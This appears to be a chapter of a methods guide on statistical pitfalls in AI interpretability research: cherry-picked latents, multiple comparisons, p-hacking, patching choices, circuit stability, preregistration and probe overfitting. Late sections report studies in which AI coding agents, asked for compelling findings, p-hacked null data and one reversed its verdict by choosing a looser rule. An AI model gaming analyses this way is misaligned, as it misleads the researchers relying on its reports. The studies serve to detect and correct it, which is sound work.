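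### Choosing components and case studies

Large dictionaries make it easy to find good examples. If only 1% of an SAE's 73,728 latents are clean, meaning that they have high precision and recall for a simple concept, there are still 737 clean latents. A paper could show ten of them in its figures and the other 727 on a website, even though the method had failed for 99% of the dictionary.

A small random sample is much better evidence of how many latents are clean than a large hand-picked one. If 20 latents drawn at random are all clean, then at least 86% of the dictionary is probably clean, because a lower share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If the 20 latents were picked by hand, the share could be as low as 20 in 73,728.

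*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used random samples to evaluate a language model designed to have few active neurons at a time. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from the neuron's top examples, then used it to classify 20 held-out passages, ten where the neuron was active and ten where it was silent. It was right 86.6% of the time, a 43% relative improvement over a conventional model of similar quality. That implies about 61% for the conventional model, compared with 50% for guessing. The experimenters also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for every one, such as planning verbs or loud noises. The classification test still favoured strong activations, because passages were selected with probability proportional to the neuron's activity on them.

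The choice of prompts matters just as much when researchers trace circuits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic, describes the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The paper also reports that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without that figure, a reader who saw one clear case study after another might assume that the method nearly always works.

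Researchers also tend to pick behaviours with simple solutions. According to the published account of the sentence about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. That rule gives the right answer on the sentences in the study, but in "Anna told Tom that Priya was ill and that Priya wanted soup, so Tom made soup for", it would give "Anna" instead of "Priya". An account of the simpler sentences can be correct and still explain little about how the model handles harder ones like this.

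### Are most neurons readable after all?

Researchers at Anthropic (2023) turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated inputs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenges this view. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and earlier helped start the OpenAI project whose descriptions Huang and colleagues audited. The essay treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

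Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and treats the number as rough. The number depends on what counts as one job and on how far down the activation range the auditor looks. For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern the Titanic, while its weaker ones also involve other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures if only strong activations are counted, but this estimate comes from "relatively small samples". Christopher Potts, one of Huang's co-authors, said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

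Goodfire's more formal follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to experiment on neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and describe them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The objection about "2001" applies here too, since random text contains few near misses. The test also doesn't show how well the description would work on ordinary text. Suppose the neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the model is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron is active. In 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

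In a different test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the description only captured a theme that a few top passages shared by accident. But the test shows only that some text fitting the description activates the neuron, not that most of it does.

The description's failure to cover weak activations may matter less than the chess example suggests. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on every token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If weak activations have so little effect, precision should give them less weight. Suppose the chess latent has an average activation of 8 on its 1,000 chess tokens and 0.5 on the other 9,000. Chess then accounts for 8,000 of its 12,500 units of total activation, or 64%, but only 10% of its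 active tokens. The 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept cover a much wider range than a top 20, because the average neuron was still active on about one in thirteen tokens.

It is uncertain how far this defence extends to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested, the share kept rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes a block of neurons that Goodfire had left untouched. A labelling study to test the 90% figure is planned.

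*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides some independent support. It compared neurons with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate part of a layer's computation. It found that the strongest neuron activations explained most of that computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's latents.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in answer to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Its inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but it promotes the same word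 in both cases. The finding is therefore compatible with those of Bolukbasi and Huang, and it doesn't show that labels based on top inputs are reliable. For example, an existing automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John.

The strong activations of most neurons in these models may well have short, correct descriptions, but the 90% figure is an informal estimate. Testing it would require a random sample of neurons, a definition of "one job" fixed beforehand, and tests on near misses.

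### Sampling and counting

Lan and colleagues advise researchers to evaluate on random or complete data and to report negative cases. For components, this means picking a random sample and showing every component in it, including the ones nobody can label. Researchers can still show their favourites if they say how they chose them.

Researchers can divide the activation range into bands and sample inputs from each. Suppose the chess latent has 500 active tokens in its top band (100% about chess), 1,500 in the middle band (20%) and 8,000 in the bottom band (2.5%). Then 500 + 300 + 200 = 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens are about chess, so the true precision is 10%. Weighting the sampled percentages by band size recovers this figure, whereas a simple average would give 41%. A researcher who thinks weak activations don't matter can instead weight the bands by their effect on the model, but should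 measure that effect first.

Measuring recall requires examples of the topic gathered without using the latent, for instance by searching for chess terms or writing new sentences about chess. The test should also include near misses, such as sentences about draughts. Precision also depends on the collection, because the same latent would look far more precise on a chess website than on general text, which is another reason to use several collections.

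Researchers can still use top examples to choose candidates if they then test those candidates separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons partly by their top passages and then tested them as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

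### When one example is enough

Researchers accused of cherry-picking often reply that one example is enough to show that something exists. If a paper claims only that a language model can contain a neuron for French text, one such neuron proves it, no matter how many of the model's other neurons are unreadable. Huang and colleagues reason similarly about interventions. If a neuron behaves as described on even one task, they regard that as strong evidence for the description. An auditor who finds one latent that a model uses to deceive people also has something worth reporting, whether or not the latent is typical.

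The reply is correct, but the example has to be sound, and even a sound example doesn't show what is typical. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They published it as an example of superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata now writes that it was the only such circuit they showed, "and the only one I ever saw", and that they misread it. By Cammarata's account, the example helped convince much of the field that networks in general are tangled.

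## Multiple comparisons and p-hacking

A cherry-picked example can be genuine, since the latent does activate on the passages in the figure. But when a team runs many tests, some will succeed by chance, and the team may report an effect that doesn't exist. The multiple comparisons problem arises when a team applies the same test to many things, such as every neuron in a network. In p-hacking, the team asks one question, analyses the data in many ways, and reports the most successful analysis.

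### Testing every unit

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Suppose a probe labels 100 replies as honest or lying and gets 60 right. A probe that guessed at random would get 60 or more right 2.8% of the time, so p = 0.028. Many researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below a threshold α of 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the probe is guessing, because that probability also depends on how likely the probe was to work before it was tested.

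If there is no effect, a single test at α = 0.05 still comes out significant 5% of the time. For m independent tests,

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

With 20 tests, this is already 64%.

Interpretability researchers often run far more than 20 tests. The standard version of BERT, an early Google language model, has 12 layers of 768 units, so checking whether each unit correlates with sentiment takes 9,216 tests. If none of the units were related to sentiment, about 461 would still look significant at the 0.05 threshold.

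False positives remain a problem even when some units do track sentiment. Suppose 300 units do, and the test detects 80% of them. The researcher then finds 240 real units and about 446 false ones (5% of the other 8,916), so roughly two thirds of the "sentiment units" are false positives.

### The dead salmon and the random network

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with fMRI, which estimates brain activity in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling, as Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) recounts. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons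 found voxels in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the task.

A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. Testing them all at a threshold of 0.05 would produce around 6,500 false positives, and even a threshold of 0.001 would produce about 130. Bennett and colleagues complained that investigators often didn't correct for multiple comparisons. When they reanalysed the salmon data with a correction, the active regions disappeared, according to Science News' *Trawling the brain*.

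*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration on an untrained BERT network with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they found the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested each for a correlation with the reviews' positive or negative labels. Some components had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing about sentiment. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that these weak correlations would not survive a correction.

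They also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because it isn't due to sampling chance. A random network's activations still carry information about the input words, and words like "awful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment. To rule out this explanation for a probe's success on a trained network, researchers need to compare it with randomised networks rather than use a stricter significance threshold.

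### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold α by the number of tests m. Each test then has at most an α/m chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most m × α/m = α. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters for neurons because their activations are often correlated.

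The drawback of the Bonferroni correction is that it misses weak but real effects. For the 9,216 BERT units, the corrected threshold is 0.0000054. With 300 reviews, a correlation has to exceed about 0.11 to reach p < 0.05, but about 0.26 to pass the corrected threshold. The stricter threshold may be worthwhile if one false claim would do serious harm, for example if a company planned to rely on a single neuron as an alarm.

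A researcher looking for candidates to study further can usually tolerate some false ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction therefore limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries, to a chosen level q. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p₍k₎ ≤ (k / m) × q,

and accepts the first k. The reason is that a threshold of p₍k₎ would let through at most about m × p₍k₎ false positives, so their share among k discoveries is about m × p₍k₎ / k. The rule picks the longest list for which this share is at most q.

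Suppose a researcher tests ten latents, the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.031 and 0.045, and the rest are above 0.2. Without correction, five latents are significant at 0.05. Bonferroni keeps only the first, because its threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Benjamini-Hochberg with q = 0.05 keeps the first three. The third p-value, 0.012, is below its threshold of 3/10 × 0.05 = 0.015, but the fourth and fifth are above their thresholds of 0.020 and 0.025.

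The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version holds under any dependence, but it divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is almost ten for the BERT units.

Either correction works only if m includes every test the team ran. A team that tests 12 layers, writes about one, and corrects for the 768 units in that layer has understated the number of tests twelvefold.

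### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a more elaborate method, model-X knockoffs, to look for SAE latents that carry information about sentiment in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model and kept the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents.

For each of these latents, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, but the method creates them without looking at the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables at once and compared the weight it gave each latent (β) with the weight it gave the copy (β̃):

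Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

If a latent adds nothing, it and its copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are accidents. For a cutoff t, the estimated share of false discoveries is

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t).

The method picks the smallest cutoff at which this is at most 10%. The cutoff here was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it, so at most 11 latents can have had values of −0.158 or below, because 12/129 is 9.3% and 13/129 is just over 10%.

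The guarantee depends on knowing how the latents' activations are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the activations with a Gaussian distribution. This fits SAE latents poorly because they are typically zero on most inputs and never negative. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be above 10%, and Enkhbayar didn't test how far above.

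According to Enkhbayar, researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. This claim is too strong even if the assumptions hold, because the false discovery rate is an average over repetitions, and any one list may contain a higher share of false discoveries. The knockoffs are also generated randomly, and the experiment used only one seed, so another run might select a somewhat different list.

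The paper also concludes that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations, but failing to pass the cutoff doesn't show this. The method tests whether a latent adds information about sentiment beyond the other 511. If two latents both track the word "terrible", the classifier may need only one of them, and the other may fail despite a strong correlation with sentiment. The result doesn't cover the 32,256 latents that Enkhbayar left out, or show whether the model uses any of the 129. It is still better evidence than 129 latents picked from a ranking of correlations, because the method estimates how many of the selected latents are wrong.

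### p-hacking without p-values

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed how much p-hacking, which they called undisclosed flexibility in collecting and analysing data, can increase false positives. They simulated psychologists who used four common practices: choosing between two outcome measures, adding participants after first checking the results, deciding afterwards whether to control for gender, and dropping an experimental condition. With all four combined, about 60% of studies of a nonexistent effect reached p < 0.05 (recounted in Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology*, 2021). Simmons and colleagues thought the true rate might be higher, since real researchers may use more such practices.

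Many interpretability papers contain no p-values. They report a probe's accuracy, a latent's automated interpretability score, or the percentage of a model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces. The choices researchers can adjust until the result looks good are therefore usually the metric, the layer, the set of prompts or the threshold. Picking the best of many results inflates the reported numbers just as it inflates significance, and a reader can't calculate by how much without knowing how many versions the team tried.

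Interpretability researchers can also try many versions of an experiment more easily than psychologists can, because they can often rerun it with another metric in minutes instead of recruiting new participants. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers can make after seeing the results, including the model and its version, the prompt wording, the tasks, and whether to retry or exclude refusals. Nearly all of these choices also arise in interpretability.

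Researchers can p-hack without cheating. Suppose a team's probe for lying performs poorly at the last token of each reply. Someone reasonably suggests averaging over the whole reply, and the score improves. The team tried averaging only because the first result was disappointing.

### Picking the best layer

A researcher who doesn't know where a model represents lying will often train one probe per layer and report the best. Suppose the model has 32 layers, no probe can detect lying at all, and each probe gets the same kind of test on 100 replies. Each probe scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best probe will score about

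50% + 2.07 × 5% ≈ 60%.

A probe chosen in advance would reach 60% by chance only 2.8% of the time, but the best of 32 probes would reach that score about 60% of the time, because 1 − (1 − 0.028)³² ≈ 0.60. A score of 60% is therefore fair evidence for a layer chosen in advance, but almost no evidence for a layer picked because it scored highest.

Each layer in a real model adds to the output of the one before, so probes on neighbouring layers receive similar activations and tend to make similar mistakes. The best score is therefore less inflated than it would be if the layers were independent. A researcher can measure the inflation by shuffling the labels at random, repeating the entire search over layers, and recording the best score. Doing this a thousand times shows how high the best score gets by chance. Because the shuffles preserve the correlations between layers, the result is usually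 less strict than a Bonferroni correction.

Researchers can also choose the layer using one set of replies and report the score on a held-out set. A bigger test set helps too, because with 10,000 replies the best of the 32 useless probes would score only about 51%.

### Patching depends on the recipe

Papers differ in how they carry out activation patching. In one common version, researchers corrupt a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore activations from the original run. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting the prompt: replacing the key words with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum", and adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the original words.

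An earlier study that used noise concluded that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of prompts. They saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it was hardly noticeable when they replaced words instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored at once.

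They also compared metrics. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can measure how much patching raises the probability of "Paris", or how much it raises the logit difference, which is the score for "Paris" minus the score for a wrong answer such as "Rome". The earlier study had claimed that the model processes the fact at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token and divided them by the effects at the tokens in the middle of the subject:

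| Way of corrupting the prompt | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

A team would conclude that the last token dominates if it reported only the top-left result, but that the middle tokens matter more if it reported only the bottom-right result.

The choice of threshold can also change conclusions. In the sentence about Mary and John, some of GPT-2 Small's attention heads lower the score of the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the sentence by replacing words and used probability as the metric, one of these heads, 11.10, had an effect of −0.022 and missed the cutoff of −0.027. A cutoff of 1.5 standard deviations would have included it. With logit difference as the metric,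 they detected the head at the original threshold. Probability can't fall below zero, and the corruption had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so the head could lower it only slightly.

For activation patching, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by replacing words instead of adding noise, and measuring logit difference instead of probability. Noise may push the model into states it never normally enters, and probability can hide attention heads that lower the correct answer's logit. Researchers can use these reasons to choose a corruption method and metric before the experiment. If they instead try several combinations and choose the one that gives the sharpest peak, they are p-hacking.

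### An 87% circuit

The circuit for the Mary and John task is the best-known circuit in a language model. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference between the right and the wrong name. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied how this score is calculated and got results from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means the circuit prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

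To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They must decide whether to ablate whole attention heads or only the connections between them, whether to substitute an average activation or one from another prompt, and whether to do this at every token or only at some. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two had used the same combination. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially, while ablating at every token lowered it. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100%.

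A circuit's score can even depend on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives a score of 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The researchers who discovered the circuit averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first. On some prompts the score was tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero.

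None of this shows that the original team chose its method to get a good number. Some methods also test different things. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences keeps that information and tests only how the model picks the right name. Both are reasonable tests, but a score of 87% is hard to interpret unless the paper states which one it used.

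### How much circuits vary

Automated methods select a circuit's components as well as score the circuit, so their selections can change the explanation itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies edge attribution patching, a popular family of these methods. They estimate how much each connection in a network matters without patching every one separately, then keep the most important connections. The paper applies them to three simple language tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

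They created 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed) and used each one to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them (the Jaccard index). The average was 0.561. Two circuits with 20 connections each would have this overlap if they shared about 14.

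Average overlap was higher for circuits from freshly generated datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). A bootstrap dataset leaves out about a third of the original prompts and repeats others, which may partly explain why bootstrapping gave the lowest overlap. The averages are not fully comparable, since one of the three tasks had no paraphrases.

The method's settings mattered more than the data. Méloux and colleagues ran the method in seven configurations on one version of Llama, using a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. Six of the seven circuits did about equally well, disagreeing with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But one of the six had ten connections, another had 28, and the two shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. A researcher could pick whichever of these two circuits made the better story, and readers would have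 no reason to object based on the error rate.

The lowest overlap, 0.071, came from the Mary and John task, where two circuits shared only one connection. This result is less informative because the circuits there were tiny and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so none of them explained the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the overlap across at least 100 bootstrap datasets and tentatively require an average above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable. Their measure counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor connections that vary across datasets. They acknowledge this limitation and that they studied only small models and simple tasks.

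### The same outputs, different rates

Research on AI behaviour has the same weakness. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examined work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers usually have another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and count answers that score below 30 as misaligned.

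Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art and music, then scored the same set of its answers using different judges and cutoffs. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, 3.7% of the answers were misaligned when only scores below 30 counted, and 9.6% when scores of exactly 30 were included. With GPT-5 mini, the rates were 8.0% and 12.9%. For another model, trained on legal data, changing the cutoff alone raised the rate from 26.9% to 42.0%.

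The boundary matters so much because the judge often gives a score of exactly 30. Gupta and colleagues solved this by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. The rate for the legal model was then 32.7% on either definition. Different judges can still disagree, so a difference of a few points between two studies may come more from the judges than from the models.

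### AI agents that search over analyses

AI agents can now run an entire data analysis, including the choice of what to test. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, depending on the agent. A single test chosen in advance would produce a significant result 5% of the time.

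Some agents corrected their results for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem. If an agent looks at twenty outcomes, picks the three most promising, and corrects for only three tests, the correction is too weak because the agent used the data to choose those three.

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when that analysis happens to look good. They calculate

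λ = P(agent picks the analysis | its result looks at least this good) / P(agent picks the analysis).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a result at least this good, given that the agent picked the analysis, is λ × p, where λ is the probability that the agent picks the analysis given such a result, divided by its overall probability of picking it. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In one replication of research on immigration, an agent picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its search. With that λ, a p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.07.

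In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false positives close to 5%. It assumes that the agent behaves consistently across reruns and that no human rewrote the prompt after seeing the results. The experiments were in economics and social science, but a researcher could also replay an agent that searches a network for latents.

Agents don't always p-hack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), seven of eleven people expected agents to p-hack or cherry-pick while writing AI research papers. Reviewers read the agents' raw model calls and all their code and found no hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The study covered only two papers. Gunsilius and colleagues had also explicitly asked for something compelling, which probably explains part of the difference between the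 studies.

The effect of a prompt can also be hard to see in numerical estimates. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which two coding agents had to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. Their estimates barely changed, but one agent reversed its written verdict. In at least one run, it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which rule it used to summarise the results, then chose the looser one.

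### Preregistration

In preregistration, researchers write down their hypothesis and analysis before they see the results, and deposit the plan with a date that others can check. For the imaginary lying detector, the team might specify the model, layer 20, the last token of each reply, 400 new replies from a named source, and AUROC as the metric. The team would also define what counts as failure, such as an AUROC below 0.7, and decide how to handle replies in which the model refuses to answer. It can still change the plan if it reports the change and the reason.

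A preregistered plan as vague as "we will test whether the model represents lying" leaves all the methodological choices open. A precise plan can still be bad if, for example, it specifies a poor corruption method.

Preregistration is harder to enforce for studies of networks than for studies of people. A psychologist usually can't run a study in secret before registering it, because recruiting participants takes time and money. Someone working with a public language model can try fifty prompts in an afternoon and register the one that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) argues that traditional preregistration therefore can't protect analyses that rely on language models, and proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't available yet. Interpretability researchers could do the same for claims that are supposed to hold across models,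 but not for a claim about one network.

### Reporting every configuration

Teams can also publish the results of every configuration they tried. For the 32 probes, one small graph of accuracy by layer is enough. If accuracy rises and falls smoothly over ten layers, luck is an unlikely explanation, whereas a single high point among layers at 50% looks like luck. Reporting this way requires a record of every attempt, including those the team abandoned early.

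Multiverse analysis goes further by including combinations of choices the team would never have tried. Researchers list the defensible options for each decision, run every combination, and report the full spread of results. A patching study with two corruption methods, three metrics, three settings for the number of layers restored and two choices of token would need 36 experiments. The table from Zhang and Nanda is a small multiverse of four combinations, and it shows that the last token's importance depends on both the corruption method and the metric.

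Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used AI agents to explore such a space. The agents received the same data and question but different prior beliefs, for example that immigration does or does not reduce support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposing effects, even when the experimenters had shuffled the data to destroy any real relationship.

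In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked a final model. Reviewers who saw only the final reports could not have noticed it widening. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a smaller sample. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

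Miao and colleagues propose reporting an m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would support a claim at least as extreme as the published one. They calculated it for an earlier study in which 42 human teams analysed the immigration data. In that study, 13.5% of the teams' results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected if the teams had picked at random among plausible analyses.

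An extreme m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong, because the unusual analysis may be the best one. A multiverse treats its analyses as roughly equally good, and they often aren't. If noise breaks the model's normal operation, the 18 of 36 patching experiments that use noise should not get half the weight. Researchers can also stack a multiverse with options that favour their conclusion. A multiverse can reliably show which choices the conclusion depends on, so that people can debate those choices.

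### Does significance matter with unlimited data?

Some researchers reply that p-values are irrelevant in interpretability. Language models can process millions of tokens, and with a million independent observations, a correlation of 0.002 is significant at the 0.05 level. Almost any neuron would then have a "significant" relationship with almost any concept, even if the relationship was too weak to be useful. These researchers conclude that papers should report effect sizes and ignore significance.

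They are right that effect size matters more. A neuron with a correlation of 0.002 explains 0.0004% of the variation in a concept, which is too little to be interesting even if the correlation survives a correction for multiple tests. Large samples also reduce the role of luck in a search, as with the 32 probes tested on 10,000 replies. But counting tokens can exaggerate the sample size, because tokens from the same passage are not independent observations.

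But selection inflates effect sizes too. The best useless probe on 100 replies appears to beat guessing by ten points, and that advantage is an effect size. More data doesn't help when the differences come from the method rather than from chance. With a million prompts instead of 145 pairs, Zhang and Nanda would have measured the four ratios in the table more precisely, but there is no reason to expect the ratios to agree. A large effect is convincing if it also appears under other reasonable methods, or if the team chose its method in advance.

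### Can anyone preregister a discovery?

Another objection is that nobody can plan a search for something they haven't thought of. A researcher who had to register every look at a neuron would find very little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this objection and exempts work that generates hypotheses from its statistical demands. Gupta and colleagues also defend exploratory studies, provided that authors label them exploratory.

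The exemption covers the search but not the claim that follows. Testing a hunch about a latent on new text is an ordinary experiment, and the researcher can preregister it in a one-page document. Such tests are easier to run in interpretability than in most sciences. A psychologist may need months to recruit new participants, but an interpretability researcher can usually collect a thousand new sentences and run them through the same network within a day.

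A team can also plan parts of the search in advance. If it doesn't know which layer matters, it can commit to searching all 32 with one metric and comparing the best layer's score with the best scores from the same search on shuffled labels. This comparison corrects for picking the best of 32 layers.

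## Overfitting: explanations that fit only the data they were built on

A team that trains 32 probes and reports the best has searched through 32 options. Training a single probe is a far larger search, because the computer adjusts thousands of weights until the probe's output matches the labels. The output can be made to match even if the labels come from coin tosses, as in the lying-detector example.

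Other explanations can also overfit to chance features of the data used to build them. A circuit can include connections that matter only for the prompts used to find it, and a written description of a latent can mention something that the ten passages that activate it most happen to share.

### Why a linear probe can fit any labels

A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations and labels everything on one side a lie. In two dimensions, the boundary is a straight line. Three points that aren't all on one line can be labelled as lies or honest replies in 2³ = 8 ways, and a straight line can separate the two groups in all eight. With four points, a line can do this for at most 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, it fails on the two labellings in which adjacent corners always differ.

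In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out the count for any number of dimensions. For N points in d dimensions, the share of labellings that a linear classifier can separate is

share = [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)] / 2^(N−1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must be in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. The share is 100% for up to d + 1 points and exactly 50% for 2(d + 1) points.

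Many language models with about eight billion parameters have activations of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on these can fit every possible labelling of up to 4,097 sentences. For 400 sentences, that is about 10¹²⁰ labellings, nearly all of them meaningless. The share of labellings the probe can fit is still above 98% at 8,000 sentences, but it falls to half at 8,194 and about 1% at 8,400.

Real activations may not use all their dimensions. If they lay in a flat region of only 50 dimensions, a probe would be unable to fit half of all possible labellings of just 102 sentences. The theorem also shows only that a separating boundary exists, and a training method that penalises large weights may not find it. A probe that fits 400 sentences perfectly may also do well on new ones, so a perfect fit does not show that a probe is bad.

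### Random labels as a control

Testing on new sentences doesn't always reveal that a probe has memorised its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. They then trained the same probes on a control task that gave each word one random category, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognising each word and memorising its category.

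Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. Their probes were either linear or small networks with a hidden layer between input and output:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

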